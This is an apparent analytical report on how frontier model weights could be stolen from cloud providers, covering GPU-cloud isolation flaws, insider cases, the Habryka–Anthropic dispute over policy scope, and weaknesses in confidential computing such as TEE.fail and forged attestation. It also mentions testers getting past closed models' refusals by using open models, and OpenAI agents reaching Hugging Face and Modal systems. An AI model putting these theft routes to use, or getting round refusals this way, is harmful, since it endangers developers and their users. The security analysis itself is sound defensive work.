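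The best public evidence about the defences of GPU clouds comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates these providers for prospective customers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers, run from about April to July 2026.

The testers worked mainly from a customer's position. They compared the software on each cluster with the oldest versions that had no known serious flaws, and they checked how the provider had set up its network, storage and monitoring. They also interviewed providers and their customers. They developed no new attacks and looked only for weaknesses that were already public, some for more than three years.

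They still found several ways for one tenant to see or reach another:

| Weak point | Cause | What a tenant could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Software that manages the cluster | Tenants shared machines and management software, and much of it was over two years out of date | Other tenants' credentials, and the ability to run programs in their environments |
| Monitoring dashboard | One access token could read everything, and only the display separated tenants | Logs and performance data for every tenant |
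| Fast network between servers | The provider had left a default group active that included everyone | 532 machine names and other endpoints on one network; 80 machines on another |
| Containers, a light form of separation between programs | Old Nvidia software with a flaw that Nvidia had already fixed | Full control of the virtual machine around the container |
| Network cards | A factory setting that trusts whoever controls the server | The small computer inside the card that helps to keep tenants apart |

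The management-software failure was the worst. The testers saw three possible ways to take over another tenant's environment and built one in an afternoon. They then demonstrated it on a second account that the provider had set up for them. An attacker who can run programs in a developer's environment can usually read whatever the developer's own software can read, including the weights on a server that is running a model.

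Nanos and colleagues don't report taking or reading any weights. Most of what they saw was information about other tenants, such as project names, how busy their chips were and how much storage they used. The tenants included banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies. One tenant on the cluster with the worst flaw was a company that runs open models for the public. An attacker there could have read its users' prompts or changed the answers they received.

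#### How common the failures were

Nanos and colleagues don't say how many of the 25 providers let one tenant reach another, so no published count supports the "most" in their title. They describe individual cases in detail and say they found "quite a few" simple vulnerabilities. At least one of the network cases seems to come from an earlier round of tests in November 2025.

The tests could mislead in either direction. The providers knew that SemiAnalysis would rate the clusters they supplied, so they had a strong incentive to supply good ones. But one provider blamed a missing security key on the rush to get the machines ready, and its ordinary customers might have received a more carefully configured cluster. SemiAnalysis also sells research on the industry and benefits from attention to its ratings. The individual findings don't depend much on its judgement, though, because the provider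 could check each one.

#### What the providers fixed

SemiAnalysis told each provider what it had found and gave them 90 days to respond. Before the deadline, SemiAnalysis either received written confirmation of a fix from each provider or checked the fix itself. The provider whose flaw exposed the intelligence agency fixed it within a week. The one with the outdated management software needed reminders over several months, then solved the problem mostly by updating the software and following its maker's instructions.

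The underlying security practices may be harder to fix. Only a handful of the GPU clouds automatically tracked security announcements, while the others largely relied on a patching cycle of a month or longer. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one GPU cloud, Together, that paid outsiders for reporting flaws.

#### Whether the hyperscalers did better

SemiAnalysis didn't name any of the providers where tenants could reach one another. It did name Microsoft's Azure for a smaller fault, an Nvidia driver older than the recommended minimum in both of the Azure environments it audited. Azure passed four other version checks, all of which an unnamed, low-rated provider failed.

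The article describes results for only one hyperscaler, Azure, and those results concern software versions. They don't show whether the testers tried to cross from one Azure tenant to another. So the tests are evidence that some GPU clouds have basic isolation failures, but they don't compare those clouds like for like with AWS, Google Cloud or Azure. The hyperscalers' custom hardware and small hypervisors should make several of these failures less likely.

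#### What this means for a large developer

A frontier developer that rents from a GPU cloud would avoid many of these problems, because such developers usually rent whole servers with no other tenants and limit what the provider's staff can do there. This prevents most of the failures that come from sharing a server or its management software.

A customer who rents a whole server normally controls its operating system, and the network card's factory setting trusts whoever has that control. Changes to the card's software can survive when the provider wipes the server for its next customer. A developer could therefore rent a server that looks clean but has a network card that an earlier tenant altered. The testers had checked only a few providers for this, and they found at least one exposed machine. They recommend that providers change the setting and reinstall the card's software between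 customers.

### Flaws in platforms that run other people's models

The failures at GPU clouds have some precedents at platforms that run models for many customers. These platforms have to accept files from strangers, and a model file can contain a program as well as weights. In 2024 the security firm Wiz uploaded malicious models to two of them, Hugging Face and Replicate, and found it could get past the barriers meant to contain them. An attacker could have used the flaws to reach other customers' private models or data. Both companies fixed the flaws, and no theft of weights through either is publicly known.

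In 2025 Wiz found a flaw in the Nvidia software that gives containers access to AI chips. A malicious container could use the flaw to take control of its host machine. Nvidia released a fix that year, but in 2026 SemiAnalysis still broke out of containers in the same way at multiple providers. Those containers ran inside virtual machines, which would have been a further obstacle for a thief, and the testers stopped once they controlled the virtual machine. On a platform that relied on containers alone, the same flaw would have given a thief control of the whole server, including every tenant's weights in its memory.

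### A stolen signing key at Microsoft

In 2023 hackers linked to China got into Microsoft's cloud email without breaking the isolation between tenants. They had obtained a signing key, the secret Microsoft's login system used to mark a session as genuine, so they could forge proof that they were logged in as somebody else. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for organisations' accounts too.

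The hackers read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. State Department staff discovered the intrusion through detailed logs that many Microsoft customers didn't have. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that examined major incidents for the government, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. At that point, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

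The hackers are known to have taken emails, and there is no public evidence that they took weights. But the same kind of failure could expose weights, because encryption in storage doesn't stop a thief who can forge the developer's login. Some of the developer's other controls might still stop the thief, such as a rule that rejects requests from unapproved networks. That rule doesn't depend on the login alone, although the cloud company also runs the system that enforces it.

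### An employee at Google

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer with legitimate access to the company's network, uploaded confidential files from it to a personal cloud account over about a year, starting in May 2022. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

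Ding took thousands of pages of documents about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers, but no model weights. The case shows that an employee of a hyperscaler could remove valuable AI secrets for months, but documents are much easier to remove than weights. Ten thousand pages of plain text, at about 3,000 bytes a page, come to 30 megabytes. The 2-terabyte model in the earlier example is more than 60,000 times larger. Under an egress limit that made copying the model out take months, the documents would take seconds or minutes.

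Ding's punishment was fairly light. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September a judge sentenced Ding to one year in prison minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. An insider with a rich buyer might accept the risk of a similar sentence.

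### Contractors and suppliers

In April 2026 a small group got unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. One member already had some access to Anthropic's systems through contract work evaluating models. The group guessed where Mythos was online using information about Anthropic's other models from a breach at Mercor, a company that makes AI training data. The group did not steal the model, according to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

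The group could use Mythos but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off access. The incident is therefore weak evidence about controls on weights, such as approval by a second employee, but better evidence about how a developer's secrets spread among its suppliers. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, but a contractor's access and a breach at another company were enough for the group to get around that restriction.

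The Fireworks breach spread among companies in a similar way. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use, and an attacker with Fireworks' valid credentials read drivers' licence data there without setting off Uber's alerts. The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents' work. According to David, those records contained other credentials, which led to tampering with an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Cursor's marketplace served the altered extension for about 11 hours. Uber and Cursor both trace their incidents to Fireworks, but neither has confirmed that the same intruder was behind both.

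Neither Uber nor Cursor has reported losing weights. But attackers could plausibly get into an AI developer's systems through an altered programming tool, because it runs on the laptops of engineers who may be able to request access to weights. Anthropic allows only approved software on staff devices, a rule that is meant to block some attacks of this kind but would help less if the company had already approved the tool.

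AI agents can exploit such connections too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and a customer account on the cloud platform Modal, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories among the things the agents reached, but does not list weights.

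### Stealing access instead of weights

Many criminals don't need the weights, which may partly explain the lack of known thefts. In "LLMjacking", a thief steals a company's credentials for a model service and uses the model, or resells access to it, while the company pays. The thief doesn't have to move terabytes of data or find the chips to run a large model.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes a growing business of this kind. Mandiant responded to several cases in 2026 across various cloud and model providers. According to its figures, quoted by Greig, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut the thieves off. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and leave others to resell the access.

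LLMjacking doesn't involve taking weights, but criminals looking for access to models can reach systems that hold weights. Fireworks linked its intruders to this trade, so they were probably looking for something else to sell when they reached its customers' incomplete weights.

### Copying abilities through a model's answers

Distillation gives a rival developer something closer to what it would want from stolen weights. The rival sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model has different weights, but it can gain many of the original's abilities for far less than they cost to develop.

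In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At an average of 4,000 bytes each, the answers would total about 64 gigabytes, or 3% of the size of the 2-terabyte model. They left Anthropic's systems as ordinary answers to customers, so an egress limit would not have stopped them. A developer has to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of questions instead.

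A distilled model is usually worse than the original. It learns best what the rival thought to ask about, and it may miss abilities that the answers don't reveal. The rival also needs its own capable model to start from, and the developer can close the accounts partway through. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once, including those that the developer's filters hide from customers.

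Open models are an even cheaper alternative for people who don't need the best. When Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refused to help SemiAnalysis write its security tests, the testers wrote the code by hand or used the open models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4. Two of the open models also refused often, and DeepSeek sometimes produced attacks that didn't work, but the testers got what they needed.

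These alternatives make the lack of recorded thefts weaker evidence that cloud security works. Thieves may have left the weights alone because they could get enough from stolen accounts, distillation or open models. They would have more reason to steal weights if developers blocked account theft and distillation while their best models pulled further ahead of open ones.

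## Could a cloud company's own staff take a customer's weights?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude, which competes with AI models they develop themselves. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Claude's developer, Anthropic, by the end of 2024, and Google had also invested. Microsoft, long the largest investor in OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. A theft that damaged a developer would cost its investors money, but a cloud company might value having the best model more than its stake.

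There is no public evidence that staff at any of the three companies have taken a customer's weights. A detailed public argument about whether they could began in November 2025.

### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic had probably broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The argument has five steps:

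1. Anthropic promised that models under ASL-3 would be "highly protected" against most thieves, and its list of those thieves included "corporate espionage teams". Amazon, Google or Microsoft could have such a team.
2. The weights run in many of these companies' ordinary data centres. Habryka inferred this from the number of cloud regions where customers could use Claude.
3. A senior executive could get the team to the machines, for instance by having someone change the access records. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or records that the cloud company couldn't alter.
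4. A competent team with unlimited physical access to a running server could copy the unencrypted weights fairly easily. Habryka cited Anthropic's own paper on the protections that would make this harder, most of which weren't standard in data centres.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably open to theft by a group that it had promised to stop.

Habryka thought Anthropic could reasonably choose not to defend against its largest American competitors, but complained that the policy promised it would.

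Habryka added in a postscript, with less confidence, that he understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and suspected that many attackers less capable than a state could get Claude's weights once Microsoft hosted them. He gave no evidence about those data centres. The 2023 theft of Microsoft's signing key supports a general worry about the company's security, but that was a failure of its login systems.

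### How Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no cloud provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that a May 2025 amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

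Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, agreed that the amendment put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. For models of that level, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and thought a theft by a cloud company would add little to that danger.

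Clinton's two answers are compatible, since a company can apply the same protections everywhere without promising that they stop every insider. But the amendment only limits what Anthropic promised and doesn't affect whether an executive could take the weights.

### Who counts as an insider

The amendment changed a single footnote, and Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model didn't change the risk much. Theft also mattered less in the scenarios about automated AI research, because the danger there generally came from the AI sabotaging the company from within.

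A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", but does not define "insider". Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its employees and contractors. Karnofsky cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose definition covers anyone with authorised access, including people at other companies.

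The text favours Habryka's reading. The footnote is on the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers, and the changelog also refers to employees. Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the standard, which would be an odd rule if the partner's own staff were mostly out of scope. RAND's 2024 report, which another commenter searched, is less helpful because its examples of insiders are nearly always employees, but it doesn't rule out others.

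Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't believe thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to weights, and thought most of the people covered worked at Anthropic.

Karnofsky then said he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean somebody with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to systems instead. The difference matters because many people can reach a machine without permission to read what is on it.

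| Person | Did Anthropic promise protection? Habryka's reading | Karnofsky's later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employee who can request access to weights | No | No |
| Cloud employee with authorised access to weights | Yes | No |
| Cloud technician or executive who can reach the machines but has no authorised access to weights | Yes | Yes |

The last row brings most of Habryka's scenario back into scope, since a cloud executive would rarely have permission to read a customer's weights. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic had promised protection against people at partner companies who had only physical access. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said that this wasn't his decision and that he didn't know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought that level of protection was unlikely, and the exchange ended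 there.

By then the argument had moved from the meaning of a word to the security of particular data centres, and neither side had public evidence about that security. Habryka's reading of the policy was more natural, but the charge that Anthropic broke the policy still depends on the fourth step, that a team with physical access could get the weights.

### Whether a cloud company could do it

Another commenter objected that competent cloud companies design their systems so that no operator can override the controls, citing AWS's Nitro System. Habryka replied that limits on logging in are different from unlimited access to the hardware. Both points are fair, since Nitro's limits and approval rules should hinder an individual employee, but a senior executive could assign the people who build and maintain those defences to bypass them.

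The thieves might not need to touch a server. On Bedrock, a team with high-level backing could go after the stored copy of the weights and its keys. AWS holds both, and Anthropic's own approval rules and egress limits don't cover them. On Azure, Anthropic operates Claude, but Microsoft owns the machines and runs the hypervisor beneath Anthropic's software.

Habryka guessed, without supporting data, that there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a corporate espionage team capable of such a theft. But the companies may not need a standing team, because they already employ the engineers who design these machines. With an executive's support, the theft looks technically plausible wherever the developer lacks hardware that can keep out the machine's owner.

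### Whether it would be worth the risk

Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. That year ended in November 2026 with no public sign of an attempt. This is weak evidence for or against the estimate, because a 6% chance already meant that an attempt was unlikely, and a successful theft might have stayed secret.

To show how a theft could become tempting, Habryka imagined that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stealing Claude's weights would make this 10% more likely, and that the chance of getting caught was under 10%. Taking the second figure as ten percentage points, the expected gain is

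$$0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.03$$

or 3% of the company's value. If the chance of getting caught is $d$ and the company would then lose a share $L$ of its value, the theft pays only if $d \times L$ is less than 0.03. At a 10% chance of getting caught, it stops paying once the loss exceeds 30%. Volkswagen, which Habryka offered as an example of a large company committing a ruinous fraud, lost about a third of its market value in two days when its emissions cheating became public in 2015.

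The 10% estimate for the risk of exposure is probably too low, because a theft on this scale would involve many people. Suppose that 20 people had to know and that each had a 5% chance of reporting it. The theft would stay secret only 36% of the time, and at that risk, a loss of 5% of the company's value would be enough to make it not worthwhile. To keep the risk under 10%, each person's chance of reporting the theft would have to be no more than about one in 200.

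Using stolen weights would further increase the risk of discovery. If a cloud company sold a copy of Claude as its own model, somebody would notice the resemblance. The company could study the weights in private or use them to train its own models, but its researchers would have to know where the material came from or avoid asking. The gain might also be smaller than it seems, because these companies already make money by selling access to Claude.

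The legal penalties are serious for individuals but fairly small for a company of this size. Under US law, a person who steals a trade secret can go to prison for up to ten years. A company can face a fine of up to three times the secret's value to it, including the research costs it avoided. For a model worth $1 billion, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, which a company worth trillions could pay. The developer could also sue for damages, which a court can as much as triple if the theft was wilful and malicious.

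Losing customers would probably hurt the cloud company more. Banks, governments and rival software companies keep their data in these clouds because they trust the owner not to look at it, and AWS has written its limits on operator access into its contracts. A critic who argued with Habryka on Twitter thought the damage to Microsoft would far exceed any benefit. Habryka replied that executives under enough pressure sometimes commit serious crimes, and Volkswagen's emissions fraud is good evidence of that. But one scandal doesn't show how often this happens, and a deliberate theft approved by a hyperscaler's leadership still seems unlikely. The reasons to steal get stronger as models become more valuable, and Karnofsky's reply also allowed for this.

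### An employee acting alone

An employee acting without the company's backing would find it much harder to steal weights, because the cloud company's controls are designed to stop this kind of theft. Nobody will alter the access records or approve a harmful software update for them. A data-centre technician can reach the machines but may not know which ones hold a particular model, while an engineer who knows may be unable to log in. An employee who did get the weights would also need to find a buyer.

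Still, Linwei Ding's case at Google shows that an employer can miss an insider who steals over a long period, and a buyer might pay far more for weights than for documents.

Criminals outside the company can also work through an employee, with or without the employee's knowledge. A commenter on Habryka's post pointed out that criminals often hack an insider and use that person's access, and doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against organised crime if it left many technical staff out of scope. Criminals could use a cloud employee's access in the same way. Anthropic promised to stop criminal gangs, but version 2.2 doesn't specify whether this includes gangs that use an excluded insider's account.

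### An employee working for a state

The risks that deter a cloud company from stealing weights, such as harm to its reputation, hardly deter a foreign intelligence service. The service can offer an employee money, training and a safe place to live afterwards, and it can pressure someone who would never have stolen for profit. It can also wait years for a recruit to reach a useful position, then combine that person's access with the work of its own hackers.

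A state agent on a cloud company's staff is probably a more realistic threat than a theft ordered by the company's executives, because the state has a strong motive and much less to lose. Version 2.2 excluded this threat under any reading of "insider", because it left out both targeted state programmes and "state-compromised insiders".

### What version 3 changed

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further training if it couldn't show that its protections met the ASL-3 standard. If temporary measures weren't enough, it would delete the weights. So if Habryka was right, Anthropic had to do more than correct the policy's wording.

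Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed those consequences and moved security stronger than ASL-3 into recommendations for the whole industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund concluded that the company hadn't lowered its existing protections but had weakened its commitments about future security. They preferred honesty about such limits to promises the company wouldn't keep, but noted that outsiders still have to rely largely on Anthropic's own reports.

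Anthropic also moved the list of attackers from the policy to its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, so the promise is now easier to change. In the first report, published in February, Anthropic still promised protection against corporate spies and kept the disputed definition of a sophisticated insider. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, had said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise this part. Habryka had suggested naming the large cloud companies as an exception, choosing a word other than "insider", or at least defining it. Anthropic did none of these in the February report, and the scope was the same in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

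In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic recommends securing models that could automate AI research against the strongest plausible attackers, but says that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet, so by this reasoning a developer that rents Google's data centres should still treat Google, a rival developer, as a possible threat.

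## Can the weights be hidden from the cloud operator?

Habryka's scenario works because a running server has to hold the weights in readable form. Confidential computing is meant to hide them from the server's owner. It protects well against an administrator who logs in remotely or a hacker who takes over the software around the model, but much less well against an owner who is willing to open the machine.

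### One model's route into a protected machine

Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or enclave. It can be a single program or a whole virtual machine, and the hardware stops everything else on the server from reading its memory, including the operating system and the hypervisor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how a developer could serve a model from one. ("Inference" means running a finished model.) For the 2-terabyte model used as an example earlier, the design works like this:

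1. The developer encrypts the weights, uploads the encrypted file to the cloud's storage and leaves the decryption key with a key service.
2. The developer and the cloud company agree on a program that will load and run the model. Both can inspect its source code, and it contains no secrets.
3. When the server starts this program, the machine measures its software by computing fingerprints of the start-up code, the operating system and the program. Any change to the software changes the fingerprints.
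4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprints and the public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the approved ones. If they match, it encrypts the model's key so that only the temporary private key, which stays inside the enclave, can open it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and starts answering prompts.

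The cloud company carries all of these messages and stores the file, but it sees only encrypted versions of the weights and their key. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the rest of the server and the network.

### Who still has to be trusted

The developer no longer has to trust everyone who can administer the server, but it still depends on the chip maker. A flaw in the chip could expose the enclave's memory, and anyone who obtained the key that signs the reports could forge them.

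The developer must also trust whoever turns the agreed source code into a working program. If the cloud company did this alone, it could add a hidden function that leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that both sides build the program separately and check that the results are identical. They also recommend using as little outside code as possible, since a tampered library would run inside the enclave, where the weights are unencrypted.

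The key service is the easiest part to get wrong. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that using the cloud company's key service, which most developers would find convenient, breaks the guarantee against the operator, because the company could bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights without any enclave. A developer can avoid this by running a key service on its own machines, though it then has to secure the service and check the hardware reports correctly. It could also put the key service inside the enclave, which RAND in effect requires for SL4 and SL5. That is harder to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

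AWS designs the Nitro hardware, writes the hypervisor, signs the attestation reports and offers the key service. Wilson told a June 2026 industry summit that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), Wilson also argued that all attestation ultimately runs on software, so customers should ask for rigorous proof that the software is sound. This is a fair point about accidental flaws, but a developer that suspects AWS itself also needs evidence that AWS's servers are running the proven software, and AWS produces that evidence.

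Google Cloud customers who use its Confidential Space product can have Intel check the hardware reports before a key service releases any keys, according to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026). The developer then doesn't have to rely on Google's checking service, although Google still owns the machines.

### From one processor to a rack of AI chips

An enclave on the main processor is not enough for a large model, because the weights have to move to accelerators. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips can extend the protected area. The processor's enclave encrypts the weights again before sending them to the accelerator, which decrypts them in its own memory. The accelerator also turns off debugging tools that could expose its contents, and signs its own report.

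Some systems instead treat an ordinary accelerator as part of a protected virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" because the weights travel unencrypted between the CPU and the accelerator.

The accelerator's memory is a weak point even in Nvidia's design. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that Nvidia controls which software can read this memory but does not encrypt it, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. Someone who could probe the memory directly might recover the weights. This should be considerably harder than tapping an ordinary memory module, because the memory sits in the same package as the chip.

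Large models also need protected links between accelerators. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and StorageReview describes it as the first rack-scale system with confidential computing throughout, including encryption on every link. Even with only the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory per GPU, the rack would hold 5.76 terabytes, more than enough for the 2-terabyte model. Training runs spread over thousands of chips are harder to protect. Jain and colleagues point out that Nvidia's protection does not cover the networks between racks, and that one unprotected machine in a cluster breaks the guarantee.

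| Accelerator | Protection from the operator | Where it is offered or used |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Enclave on the chip, encrypted link to the processor | Google Cloud, generally available |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Enclave on the chip, encrypted link to the processor | Google Cloud, with one model in preview in June 2026 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Enclave covering the whole rack | In production since about June 2026 |
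| Google TPU, sixth generation onwards | Machines that nobody can log in to and that run only approved software | Google's own Private AI Compute service |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Nitro's ban on operator logins, plus attestation of the server's software | AWS |

Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius among the clouds adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. Google and AWS are not listed, but Google already offers the technology, so the list is incomplete.

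It is debatable whether Google's and Amazon's own chips belong in the same category as Nvidia's. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) calls the security of its TPU machines "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment). The blogger elsiejang1 wrote in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Both companies mainly restrict what staff can do on machines that the company itself designs and checks. That should stop an ordinary employee, but it gives a developer little independent evidence about the company. Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so, as elsiejang1 notes, its weights are only as secure as the weakest of the three.

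### The cost in speed

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports 98% of normal performance with confidential computing. Jain and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 that found responses took about 10% to 20% longer. The slowdown depends on the chip, the model and how much data moves between processor and accelerator, so both figures could be right for different workloads.

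Based on Nvidia's figure, a developer with 10,000 accelerators would need about 200 more to make up for the lost output. It would need about 2,000 more if a 20% delay reduced each chip's output proportionally. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, reported in 2026 that the penalties in cost, speed and complexity were on track to disappear that year.

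### Whether any frontier developer does this

As of December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have said publicly that its main service hides the weights from the cloud operator.

Anthropic has come closest to describing such a service, but its 2025 paper is only a design. It covers only inference and leaves out the security of links between accelerators. According to the paper, an insecure backup of the weights could defeat the system. For models that need SL4 or above, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest hiding the weights even from the developer's own staff, from training onward. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) describes the paper as the result of a research collaboration.

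In June 2026 Anthropic's Jason Clinton told the same summit that defenders would soon depend on models that can find software flaws, and therefore on those models' weights staying secret. Clinton (2026) called confidential computing "the control that protects the control". In the published abstract, he does not say that Anthropic uses it to serve Claude. Mantle's attestation reports give Claude in Amazon Bedrock some similar protection, but that protection depends on AWS, which runs the service.

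OpenAI has also been exploring confidential computing. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali discussed how confidential computing and attestation could protect users' data without giving up safeguards against misuse.

Google runs some of its Gemini models on the protected TPU machines through a service called Private AI Compute. The service supports features on personal devices that need sensitive data, such as messages or the contents of a screen, and is designed to keep that data from Google's staff. Google owns both the weights and the data centres, so the service doesn't have to hide a customer's model from a cloud company.

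The most relevant system in operation is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI features for Apple devices and which Apple began extending to Google's data centres in June 2026. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the system uses Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs with confidential computing, plus Google's Titan chip. Apple decides what software can run and keeps a permanent record of every machine in the system. For components that could leak users' data, it requires evidence from security hardware made by at least two independent companies. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google wrote open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

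Apple's system shows that a company can run large models on a rival's machines with strong technical limits on that rival. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026. It designed them to protect users' data, but they would also protect weights if the developer ensured that the weights could be decrypted only inside the enclave. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argued in December 2025 that a thief would then have to break the same defences that protect users' prompts. It gave a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

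According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, set out four levels of trustworthy AI inference at the June summit and argued that most production systems reach the first at best.

### Cheap hardware against expensive chips

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeated TDX and SEV-SNP, the enclave protections of current Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server to install a device that records traffic between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000.

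TEE.fail extracted secret keys from the encrypted memory traffic of fully updated machines, including some of the keys that sign attestation reports. The attack worked because the encryption is deterministic, so repeated data can produce recognisable patterns. Two other attacks disclosed in the same month, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail also worked on the newer DDR5.

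Nvidia's protection was affected too, because a protected GPU normally works with a protected processor. As SecurityWeek reported, an attacker with the stolen keys could run AI workloads without any enclave protection while the machine still passed the checks.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Both companies consider physical attacks of this kind outside what the technology is designed to stop. A developer can still install updates against software flaws, but it can't expect one to solve this problem on existing servers.

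Researchers have also found attacks that don't require a device inside the server. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's protection, and HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024 by observing changes in encrypted memory. AMD has responded to some of this work by making its newest processors hide encrypted memory from other software on the machine, but TEE.fail bypassed this by reading traffic outside the chip.

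### When the operator is the suspected thief

Physical access is a major obstacle for most attackers. A criminal on the internet would need someone inside a guarded building, and other tenants have no physical access to the hardware. But the cloud company owns the building and decides who may open a server.

A thief with a stolen signing key might not need to touch the server that runs the model. The thief could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one and request the key that decrypts the weights from the developer's key service. The signature would be valid and the fingerprints would match, so the service would release the key to a machine whose owner could read everything on it. A signing key from one server could be enough, and the cloud company could take it from a server that the developer had never used.

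The developer can make this harder by releasing keys only to machines on an approved list and by requiring a second report from another company's hardware. Apple's record of machines and its two sources of evidence are similar measures. But if Google were the thief, evidence from its own Titan chip would offer little assurance, and the protection would depend mostly on Intel or Nvidia.

Confidential computing would still make a company-backed theft harder. Without it, a small team with control of the hypervisor might be able to copy the weights from memory. To defeat it, the company would need people who could attack the hardware and others to supply the machine and keep it hidden, and each extra person could report the theft. An employee acting alone would have to bring equipment into a monitored data centre and open a server without anyone noticing.

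So Habryka's claim that a competent team with unlimited physical access could get the weights is still plausible, even if the developer uses today's confidential computing. The researchers extracted keys in a laboratory, which is easier than secretly taking a frontier model from a working data centre, but a cloud company could afford the equipment.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

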